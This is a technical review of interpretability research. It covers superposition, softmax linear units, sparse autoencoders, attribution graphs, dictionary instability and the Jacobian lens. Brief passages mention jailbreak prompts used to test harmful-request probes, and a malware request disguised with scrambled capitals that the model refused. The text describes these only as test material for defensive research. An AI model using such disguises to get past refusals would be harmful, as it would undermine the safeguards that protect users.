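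Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, make every circuit they belong to harder to read. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images that Olah and colleagues generated to activate it contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtle property that cats and cars share. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which researchers can't examine individually.

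Another circuit suggested where such neurons come from. A neuron in a middle layer detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads this neuron's output over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, and has no neuron for cars alone. The network has already separated cars from everything else, so the mixing is not a failure to tell cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, and suggested that it saves neurons. As long as a car and a dog rarely appear in the same place, later layers can distinguish them.

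*Zoom In* mentions two possible remedies, a post hoc one of "unfolding" a trained network into one with purer neurons and an intrinsic one of training networks that have no polysemantic neurons to begin with. Choosing between them required a better understanding of why superposition happens.

### The superposition hypothesis

A layer with 100 neurons has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are *nearly* at right angles, and their number grows exponentially with the number of neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these extra directions to store additional features. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, a reading along any overlapping direction also changes slightly.

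Superposition and polysemantic neurons are different things, although people often treat them as one. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two features stored on two neurons. If each feature has its own neuron, both neurons are easy to read. If the two feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. But the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other, and rotating them back restores the original arrangement. Polysemantic neurons alone are therefore weak evidence for superposition, though superposition does make them unavoidable because there are more features than neurons.

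Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied networks small enough for them to see superposition directly. The team, mostly at Anthropic, gave the network a list x of n feature values, made it compress them into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and trained it to recover the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a matrix of weights with m rows and n columns, and its i-th column, Wᵢ, is the direction in which the network stores feature i. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. b is a list of n adjustable constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of WᵀW is a dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ, which measures how much the directions of features i and j overlap.

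Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so the team invented them. Each feature was zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Each also had an importance I, which determined how much errors in it counted:

loss = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Both properties also occur in real data. For instance, most words in a text have nothing to do with music, so a feature for music would be sparse. A floppy-ear detector is important for telling dog breeds apart, while many other features would improve a network's predictions only slightly.

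Suppose just one feature is active, at full strength. Summed over the features that could be the active one, the loss is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(Wᵢ·Wᵢ + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum falls when the network represents more features. The second is the loss from interference, which ReLU changes a great deal. In a linear network, positive and negative overlaps are equally harmful, and storing more than m features is never worthwhile. With ReLU, a negative overlap adds nothing to the loss here, because it pushes the reading for an absent feature below zero and ReLU sets it back to zero. A negative bias can cancel small positive overlaps in the same way.

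Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. In larger toy networks, the less important features went into superposition first, and the most important ones did so only at high sparsity.

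These changes were abrupt. A network with two features and one dimension can ignore the extra feature, give it the whole dimension, or store both features in opposite directions. The team calculated the loss for each option and showed that the best one switches suddenly as sparsity or importance changes. They found this somewhat encouraging because it suggests that superposition disappears completely under some conditions.

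### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon's features are numbered 1 to 5 around the circle, and each direction has a length of 1. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31. All other pairs are 144 degrees apart and overlap by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. The table shows the value for each feature before and after the network applies a bias of −0.31 and ReLU.

| Active features, each with value 1 | Readings for features 1 to 5 | After bias and ReLU |
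|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, ReLU alone removes the two negative readings, and the bias removes the two positive ones. The bias also lowers the correct reading from 1 to 0.69. The trained networks used slightly longer vectors, which offset this loss. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, for example, a single feature at full strength would come back as exactly 1 and the others as 0. Weaker values would still come back too low, with 0.5 becoming 0.28 and anything below about 0.31 becoming 0.

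The network also recovers two neighbouring features correctly when they are active together. But when features 1 and 3 are active together, their directions mostly cancel, and what remains points towards feature 2. The network then outputs feature 2, which is absent, and misses features 1 and 3, which are present. Five of the ten possible pairs fail in this way.

No arrangement of the five directions can remove the overlaps. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound for n directions of length 1 in m dimensions: the squared overlaps, counting each pair in both orders, must add up to at least n(n − m)/m. For five features in two dimensions that is 7.5, which the pentagon matches exactly. The overlaps do harm less often when features are rarely active together. If each feature is active 20% of the time, independently of the others, about 39% of the inputs that contain any active feature contain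 two or more. This falls to 20% if each feature is active 10% of the time, and to 2% if each is active 1% of the time. Sparsity matters so much because, when features are rare, the network can represent three more features than it has dimensions and confuse them on only a small share of the inputs that contain any of them.

Superposition also means that a low score from a linear probe doesn't show that the information is missing. Shi and colleagues consider two features, each either 0 or 1, stored in opposite directions along one dimension. A ReLU readout fails only when both features are active, so it becomes almost perfect as they become rarer. The best linear readout never explains more than half of the variance in either feature, however rare they are.

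The networks in these examples only store features. To see whether a network can also calculate with features in superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained one to compute the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive and one for negative values, so 40 neurons would cover only 20 features. With dense features, each neuron processed one feature. As the features became sparser, each neuron processed more of them, until every neuron was highly polysemantic. The team suggested that real networks may be noisy imitations of much larger, sparser networks in which each feature has its own neuron.

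Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results in toy networks, but it is harder to establish whether real networks behave the same way. Elhage and colleagues point out that, as their theory predicts, polysemantic neurons become more common in InceptionV1's later layers, where features are presumably rarer. This evidence is indirect, and they doubted that the neat geometry would carry over to real networks. The toy model also assumes that features lie along fixed directions. In a real network, researchers have to establish that they do and also find the directions.

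*Toy Models of Superposition* proposed three ways to deal with superposition, which correspond closely to the approaches in this debate. Researchers could train models without it, find the hidden directions in an ordinary model afterwards, or change the training so that the directions are easier to find later. The first was easy in the toy networks, where a penalty on the total size of the hidden activations removed superposition but increased the loss. The paper predicted that removing superposition from a language model would reduce performance substantially, because language has a huge number of very rare features. For example, models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including some of the paper's authors, whose names probably make up far less than a millionth of the text.

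### Softmax linear units

Much the same team had already tried the first option on language models in *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), published three months before the toy models paper. They wanted a network that would be easier to reverse-engineer, though they did not expect anyone to be able to read it immediately. They reasoned that since people design the architecture as well as study it, they could design it to make reverse-engineering easier.

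They changed the activation function, the nonlinear step that each neuron in an MLP applies to its input. Many transformers use one called GeLU, which is approximately x × sigmoid(1.7x) and treats every neuron separately. (The sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1.) The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the neurons compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in the layer. Softmax turns it into positive shares that add up to 1, with the share of neuron i equal to exp(xᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(xⱼ) over all the neurons. The function then multiplies each input by its share. The paper gives these approximate examples for four neurons:

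- (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes (4, 0, 0, 0).
- (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes (2, 0, 2, 0).
- (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

A feature that activates one neuron strongly passes through almost unchanged, while one spread over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training should therefore favour giving each feature its own neuron.

Models with SoLU and no other change performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The team then added a LayerNorm after the SoLU, which essentially eliminated this loss in performance. LayerNorm is a standard operation that subtracts the average from a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation, so that the result has the same overall size each time. In models from one layer to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters, the SoLU versions performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size. They were somewhat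 better at arithmetic and somewhat worse at trivia questions, but showed no consistent difference across seven sets of tests. Training was less than 1% slower.

To measure readability, some of the authors looked at 60 randomly chosen neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they saw about 20 passages that activated it strongly, with the relevant words highlighted. They had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

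In models of up to 40 layers, about 35% of the ordinary neurons passed, compared with about 60% of the SoLU neurons. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 33% and 42%. The authors didn't know why the benefit shrank, but suggested that larger models might represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognize. They also tested a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU. Its result was about halfway between those of the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU didn't account for the whole improvement.

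The readable neurons helped the researchers explore the models. In the first layers, where the team had previously made almost no progress, they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. A neuron in a middle layer responded to numbers only when they counted people. In a one-layer model, a neuron that responded to base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits) also directly raised the probability of more base64 text. The researchers could therefore check how this neuron affected the output as well as what activated it.

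### What LayerNorm let through

The LayerNorm that restored performance also undid part of SoLU's intended effect. In a layer of eight neurons, SoLU turns an input of 4 to one neuron and 0 to the rest into a vector of length about 3.5. It turns an input of 1 to four neurons and 0 to the other four into a vector of length about 0.37, roughly a tenth as long. LayerNorm then rescales both vectors to the same length. Later layers can therefore still read a feature spread across several neurons, and training puts much less pressure on the model to move that feature onto a single neuron.

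The same point follows from the formula. The denominator of softmax divides every activation in the layer by the same number, and LayerNorm cancels any such factor, so

LayerNorm(SoLU(x)) = LayerNorm(x × exp(x))

The exponential still makes large inputs stand out, but the shrinking of spread-out features is visible only between the two operations, where the raters were looking.

Elhage and colleagues found some evidence that the models exploited this. One of them studied a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially before parts of the body, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among the weaker activations, far more examples failed to fit after LayerNorm than before it. The test was informal and unblinded and covered only one neuron, but they thought the effect was too large to be an accident. They concluded that LayerNorm probably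 "smuggled" some features past SoLU as small activations, and that these features might now be harder to study than in an ordinary model. A researcher who looked only at the SoLU activations could easily miss these features without realizing it.

A SoLU neuron may carry information that its label leaves out, as in concept leakage. The performance results also suggest this, since preventing superposition made the models worse, and the operation that restored their performance also let superposition back in. "Softmax Linear Units" describes this as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition over other explanations of polysemantic neurons.

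In a note added later, the authors say they had become more pessimistic about the readability scores, because a neuron's strongest activations can all fit one rule while its weaker ones fit several others. This is especially likely when a model is designed to make strong activations cleaner, as the SoLU models were. The rise from 35% to 60% is good evidence that people could find a main meaning for more neurons, but it doesn't show that those neurons had only one meaning.

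### Engineering monosemanticity in toy models

A neuron that responds to only one feature is monosemantic. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) asked whether training could produce such neurons without worsening performance. In their main task, a fixed random projection compressed 512 sparse features into 64 numbers, and a network with one layer of neurons had to recover the features. On average, eight features were active at a time. They scored each neuron by dividing its response to its strongest feature by the sum of its responses to all 512, and counted it as monosemantic if the score was above 0.999.

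With 1,024 neurons, networks trained at different learning rates (the size of the steps by which training changes the weights) reached the same loss by very different methods. At low learning rates, most neurons were polysemantic. At the highest, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the last four had neurons that narrowly missed the threshold for being monosemantic. The network trained at the highest rate was far easier to read than the others, but comparing their performance would not have shown this.

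The monosemantic neurons all had moderately negative biases, which fits the pentagon example, since a negative bias removes weak interference from other features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every neuron with a bias of about −1. A bias that low keeps every neuron inactive at first, which would prevent learning, so they gradually moved the biases towards zero until neurons began to respond and ordinary training could take over. They stopped this adjustment halfway through training. Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with a loss about as low as before. A penalty on activations gave similar results, but had to be tuned to be strong enough to work without damaging performance.

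Even the most monosemantic networks kept some polysemantic neurons. There were 33 with 32-dimensional inputs, 65 with 64 dimensions, and 130 with 128. The researchers found that these neurons mainly perform a linear calculation that adjusts the network's confidence in its answers, but they couldn't explain why the neurons slightly outnumbered the input dimensions.

The method needed many neurons. With more neurons than features, the monosemantic networks did slightly better than the polysemantic ones, but with 256 to 512 neurons they did slightly worse. The method also needed sparse features, and almost no monosemantic neurons remained once the average number of active features reached about twice the number of input dimensions. A real language model may have far more features than it could practically have neurons. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed for each extra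 neuron by removing connections at random before training, but removing even a modest number increased the loss so much that fully connected layers did better with the same computation.

### The turn to decomposition after training

Anthropic's researchers kept trying to train superposition away after these papers, but had given up by October 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), including Jermyn and Schiefer, report that they had gone as far as training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, because features can't overlap if their neurons are never active together, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

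Their explanation is a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Each input contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model is certain when A is present and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, so its average loss is

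¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to choose between two tokens, and its loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The model performs better when its only neuron is polysemantic and carries a little information about every input than when that neuron carries full information about a quarter of the inputs. This holds even though there is no superposition.

Jermyn and colleagues used squared error, which would not produce this preference. The squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer add up to an average of 0.5 in both cases. The readable and unreadable solutions may therefore have had equal losses partly because of how the toy networks were scored. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes in architecture could not make a language model fully monosemantic.

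The example does not fully support that conclusion. With three neurons, one each for A, B and C, the model could recognize D from the fact that none of them is active, and reduce its loss to zero without any polysemantic neuron. The argument assumes a shortage of neurons, which is reasonable for language but need not hold. It also concerns only models in which every neuron has exactly one meaning. SoLU had already shown that a change in architecture could make more neurons partly readable, and neither result provides much evidence about designs that limit the connections between neurons, apart from the random wiring that Jermyn and colleagues tried.

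Still, decomposition after training had practical advantages. *Toy Models of Superposition* had pointed out that it can't damage a model's performance, because the model doesn't change. The sparse autoencoder, a second network that does the decomposing, can have many more units than the layer it describes, so it isn't short of neurons in the same way. Bricken and colleagues could also train it on squared error, which removed the incentive they had found in cross-entropy. But researchers had to guess how many features to look for, and the language model's training no longer helped to separate them. They also didn't know whether the language model itself used the features they found.

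## 2023 to 2026: features extracted after training and how far they can be trusted

In the sparse autoencoders that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder turns an activation vector x from the trained model into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder then rebuilds an approximation of x from z. Each position in z stands for one feature, and its value is how strongly that feature is active on the current input.

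### The sparse autoencoder

The encoder and the decoder are both simple functions:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction dⱼ in the model's activation space, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … plus a constant. The list is typically 16 to 64 times as long as x, according to Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Training adjusts both steps to minimize

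‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

averaged over many activations. The first term penalizes a bad reconstruction. The second penalizes active features, and λ sets the balance. The directions normally have a fixed length of 1, since otherwise the network could escape the penalty by making every zⱼ tiny and every direction long.

Suppose that activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, and it also equals 5 times the third. Both descriptions are exact. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7 for the description with two directions and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the description with one, so training favours the description with one. An encoder can produce it by taking the dot product of the activation with each direction, which gives 3, 4 and 5, and adding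 biases of −4, −4 and 0. ReLU then leaves 0, 0 and 5.

The example shows two side effects of the penalty. First, a value of 4.95 gives a slightly lower loss than 5, because it reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error, so features come out too weak. Later designs avoid this by limiting the number of active features directly. TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest values, and JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature. Second, and more seriously, the autoencoder would describe two properties as one even if the language model had computed them separately, with strengths 3 and 4. If the two properties occur together often enough for the dictionary to include their combination, the loss does not favour the model's own variables over a shorter description.

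In 2023 Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One of them had about 4,000 features, many of which responded to easily recognized kinds of text, such as DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. A year later Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held it at a very high value, Claude mentioned the bridge whatever the question was. Interventions like this show that a feature can affect the output, but not that the model ordinarily uses it as its label suggests.

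### From features to circuits

A dictionary for one layer lists the features present there, but it does not show how the model computes the next layer's features from them. The MLPs in between are nonlinear, so the effect of one feature on another depends on everything else that is active. A transcoder deals with this by approximating the MLP itself, predicting its output from its input through a sparse set of features.

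Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If xₗ is the residual stream at layer l and yₗ the output of the MLP there, then

aₗ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = W₁→ₗ a₁ + W₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Wₗ→ₗ aₗ

where aₗ lists the feature activations and Wₖ→ₗ is the decoder from layer k to layer l. The training loss again adds reconstruction errors, over all layers, to a sparsity penalty. Cross-layer features make circuits shorter. On a prompt about national capitals, a transcoder confined to single layers produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, and the cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. The drawback is that the original model may really pass the information along step by step, in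 which case the shorter circuit is misleading.

Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a complete replacement model. For a small 18-layer language model, the best replacement had the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test excluded easy prompts by using only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model for which Anthropic trained a transcoder with 30 million features.

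Researchers therefore make two further changes before they study a particular prompt. They copy the attention patterns from the original model's run and hold them fixed, and they add an "error node" wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. The result reproduces the original output exactly, but only because the error nodes supply whatever was missing. With attention fixed, the effect of an earlier feature on a later one is linear:

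edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

A feature with activation 3 and a weight of 0.5 to another feature adds 1.5 to that feature's input. These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph, which can have millions of them even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes with little influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20%.

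The best-known example comes from a companion paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They grouped the important features by hand according to related meanings. In the graph, the "Dallas" group activates a "Texas" group, and "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both activate "say Austin". A direct path also runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorized shortcut.

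The graph describes the replacement model, so the group tested it on Haiku itself. They inhibited groups of features by setting each feature to a negative multiple of its usual value. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" mostly unaffected, and Haiku output other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" led to completions that were not capitals. When the group replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, Haiku output "Sacramento". This is good evidence for an intermediate step that represents the state, because a pure shortcut from Dallas to Austin would not produce Sacramento.

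### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even these successes captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Attention accounts for many of the failures. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that Haiku answered B because something had marked B as correct, but it does not show how the model arrived at 1945.

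Other failures come from reconstruction error. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the refusal to its source. The dictionary can also divide concepts too finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

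They also measured faithfulness more generally. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. When they made the same change to the activations of the real model and of the error-corrected replacement, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew with each further layer. A graph is therefore more trustworthy for neighbouring steps than for long chains, which are often what people want to understand. Anthropic nevertheless treated the graphs as a useful source of hypotheses, and its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular open models.

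### Comparison with simple probes

If autoencoders find the concepts that a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by using autoencoder features to detect harmful requests. They compared an ordinary linear probe, trained on labelled activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with sparse probes, which could use only a few autoencoder features. They expected the ordinary probe to do better on familiar kinds of prompt, since it could use the whole activation vector. They expected the sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar kinds, since a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

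The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful ones included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless ones quoted a harmful request but only asked the model to count the words in it. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless prompts made to look harmful that the probes had not been trained on.

The ordinary probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes on a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features could, and they also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation. It scored almost the same as a probe on the original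 activation on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, so the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information.

It is unclear what the result implies about the features themselves. "Harmful intent" may not be a single concept for the model, or even a simple combination of a few. In that case, even a perfect dictionary would have performed worse than a probe trained with labels for exactly this question. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility and say they are no longer sure that even an ideal autoencoder should do better. They did find one use for their dictionary, which was to reveal a flaw in the training data. A feature for question marks separated the harmless prompts from the harmful ones because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before the comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe too.

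Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods, as well as sparse autoencoders, could detect accidental patterns and poor-quality datasets, for example by looking for the texts on which an ordinary probe responds most strongly. This matters because unsupervised methods should be most useful for finding unexpected patterns, whereas a probe needs somebody to choose the concept first. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that autoencoder probes did not consistently beat the alternatives under difficult conditions either. They do not rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

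### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

If an autoencoder recovered the features that the language model really has, the random weights it starts training from should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched the features of the two autoencoders in each pair one to one to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match.

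The two dictionaries for Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their 32,768 features. The two for the larger Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. The team then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia. On average, about 35% of the features in one dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were hard to interpret, but some had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatic test rated that description as quite accurate. Its partner in the other dictionary had an average similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to fragments of words. A researcher with only the second dictionary would have had no reason to suspect that the first feature existed. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather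 than a list of features "truly used" by the model. How many features two dictionaries share depends on the autoencoder's design. Autoencoders with the older ReLU and penalty were more stable than TopK ones, and earlier studies with smaller ReLU dictionaries had found that more than 90% of features were shared.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted how often each feature of one reappeared in the others. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never, and the average rate was about 75%. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionaries were smaller and the criterion for a match was looser, because only the decoder directions had to agree.

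Removing the stable features also damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. This ratio was chosen because unstable features are active less often and more weakly. Unstable features mostly responded to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

The individual directions of the unstable features differed between seeds, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space, so even these features were not simply noise. Similarly, two people can give positions on the same flat map using different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and north-west. On this account, an autoencoder reliably finds the right region but chooses the axes within it partly by chance.

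That argument is a good defence of dictionaries as general descriptions of what a layer contains. It is less helpful for naming each feature and following it through a circuit, since the names are attached to the axes. A feature with low average impact can also be important. For example, a feature for a rare but dangerous behaviour would have almost no effect on average loss.

### Random baselines

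Researchers do not know a language model's true features, so they judge dictionaries by indirect scores. To test whether good scores imply the right features, Korznikov and colleagues first used artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 active features. They gave the autoencoders dictionaries with exactly 3,200 entries and set the correct level of sparsity.

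When some features were much more common than others, as they are in language, all four designs captured 71% of the variance in the activations. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but an autoencoder with a slightly softer limit on active features found only 3 of the 3,200. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing almost all the features, and whether it does depends on small design choices.

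For real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, the team built three versions of the autoencoder, each with some of its weights fixed or constrained during training. One version fixed the decoder directions at random values. Another fixed the encoder weights, which roughly determine which texts activate each feature. The third let the decoder directions change but kept their cosine similarity to the random starting point at 0.8 or more.

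At one typical setting, the third version scored 0.87 on how well automatic descriptions predicted its features' activity, compared with 0.90 for normal training. It scored 0.69, compared with 0.72, on how well a single feature identified a concept such as sentiment. It scored 0.73, compared with 0.72, on whether editing features changes one fact without changing related facts. Some of its features were recognizable, such as words for kindness and other positive traits.

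The third version is less random than it sounds, because its limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees and its encoder was free to learn. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. After turning 37 degrees, a direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 with one that fits the data better. The fully fixed versions did clearly worse in two of the tests. Random decoder directions captured 58% of the variance at a setting where normal training captured 85%, and scored about 0.6 on the editing test against roughly 0.73. These gaps suggest that normal training learns something about the model.

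On the single-feature test, however, an autoencoder with random directions matched a normal one, at 0.70 each. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, a few will track almost any common concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a rejection of the approach. A new design that beat these baselines by a wide margin would give better evidence than existing scores do. The results do undermine the common inference that a feature people can easily describe is one the model has. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws a related conclusion in its subtitle, that functional behaviour "does not guarantee feature reproducibility".

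### Many circuits for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied circuits without an autoencoder in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, so any ambiguity they found could not come from a second network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit made of its own neurons and connections.

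They found 85 different circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Two candidates compute the same function by different steps:

| A | B | A or B | Not both | Only B | Only A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
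| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first algorithm computes "A or B" and "not both", and outputs 1 if both results are true. The second computes "only B" and "only A", and outputs 1 if either result is true. To test whether some neurons carry one of these intermediate variables, the team used activation patching on them and checked that the output changed as it would in the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

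There may be multiple explanations partly because the tests are lenient. The circuit test checks only whether a circuit is sufficient, and a circuit can remain sufficient after idle parts are added to it. If two separate circuits are each sufficient, neither is necessary, and the network should be described as having both. But the second experiment is harder to dismiss, because it used interventions, which researchers usually regard as the strongest evidence for a mechanism. The task may also be unusually ambiguous, since it has only four basic inputs on which two algorithms could produce different outputs. A larger task would rule out more explanations, but a larger network also has many more candidate explanations, too many to check.

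Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. One can pragmatically accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. This suits an engineer who wants to correct a particular error, but is less suitable for an auditor, because two explanations that agree on every test so far may predict different behaviour on an untried input.

### The Jacobian lens

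Researchers have continued to develop sparse autoencoders. In June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) described a version in *Circuits Updates* that averages over a whole turn of a conversation. But the most prominent new post hoc tool of 2026 is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in July in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It translates an activation in the middle of a model into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text, and it does this without training a dictionary.

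A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each number in the final layer's residual stream changes after a tiny change to each number in an earlier layer's. The researchers calculate this table for many positions in a thousand texts and take the average:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t

where t is the position of the change and t′ is the same position or a later one. To read an activation hₗ, they multiply it by Jₗ and then apply the model's usual last step, which turns a vector into a score for each word in the vocabulary:

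lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Jₗ hₗ))

An older method, the logit lens, skips Jₗ and applies the last step directly. That works in late layers but often gives nonsense in earlier ones, where the model stores information in a different form. Averaging over many texts is meant to separate an activation's general effect on what the model is likely to output from its effect in one context.

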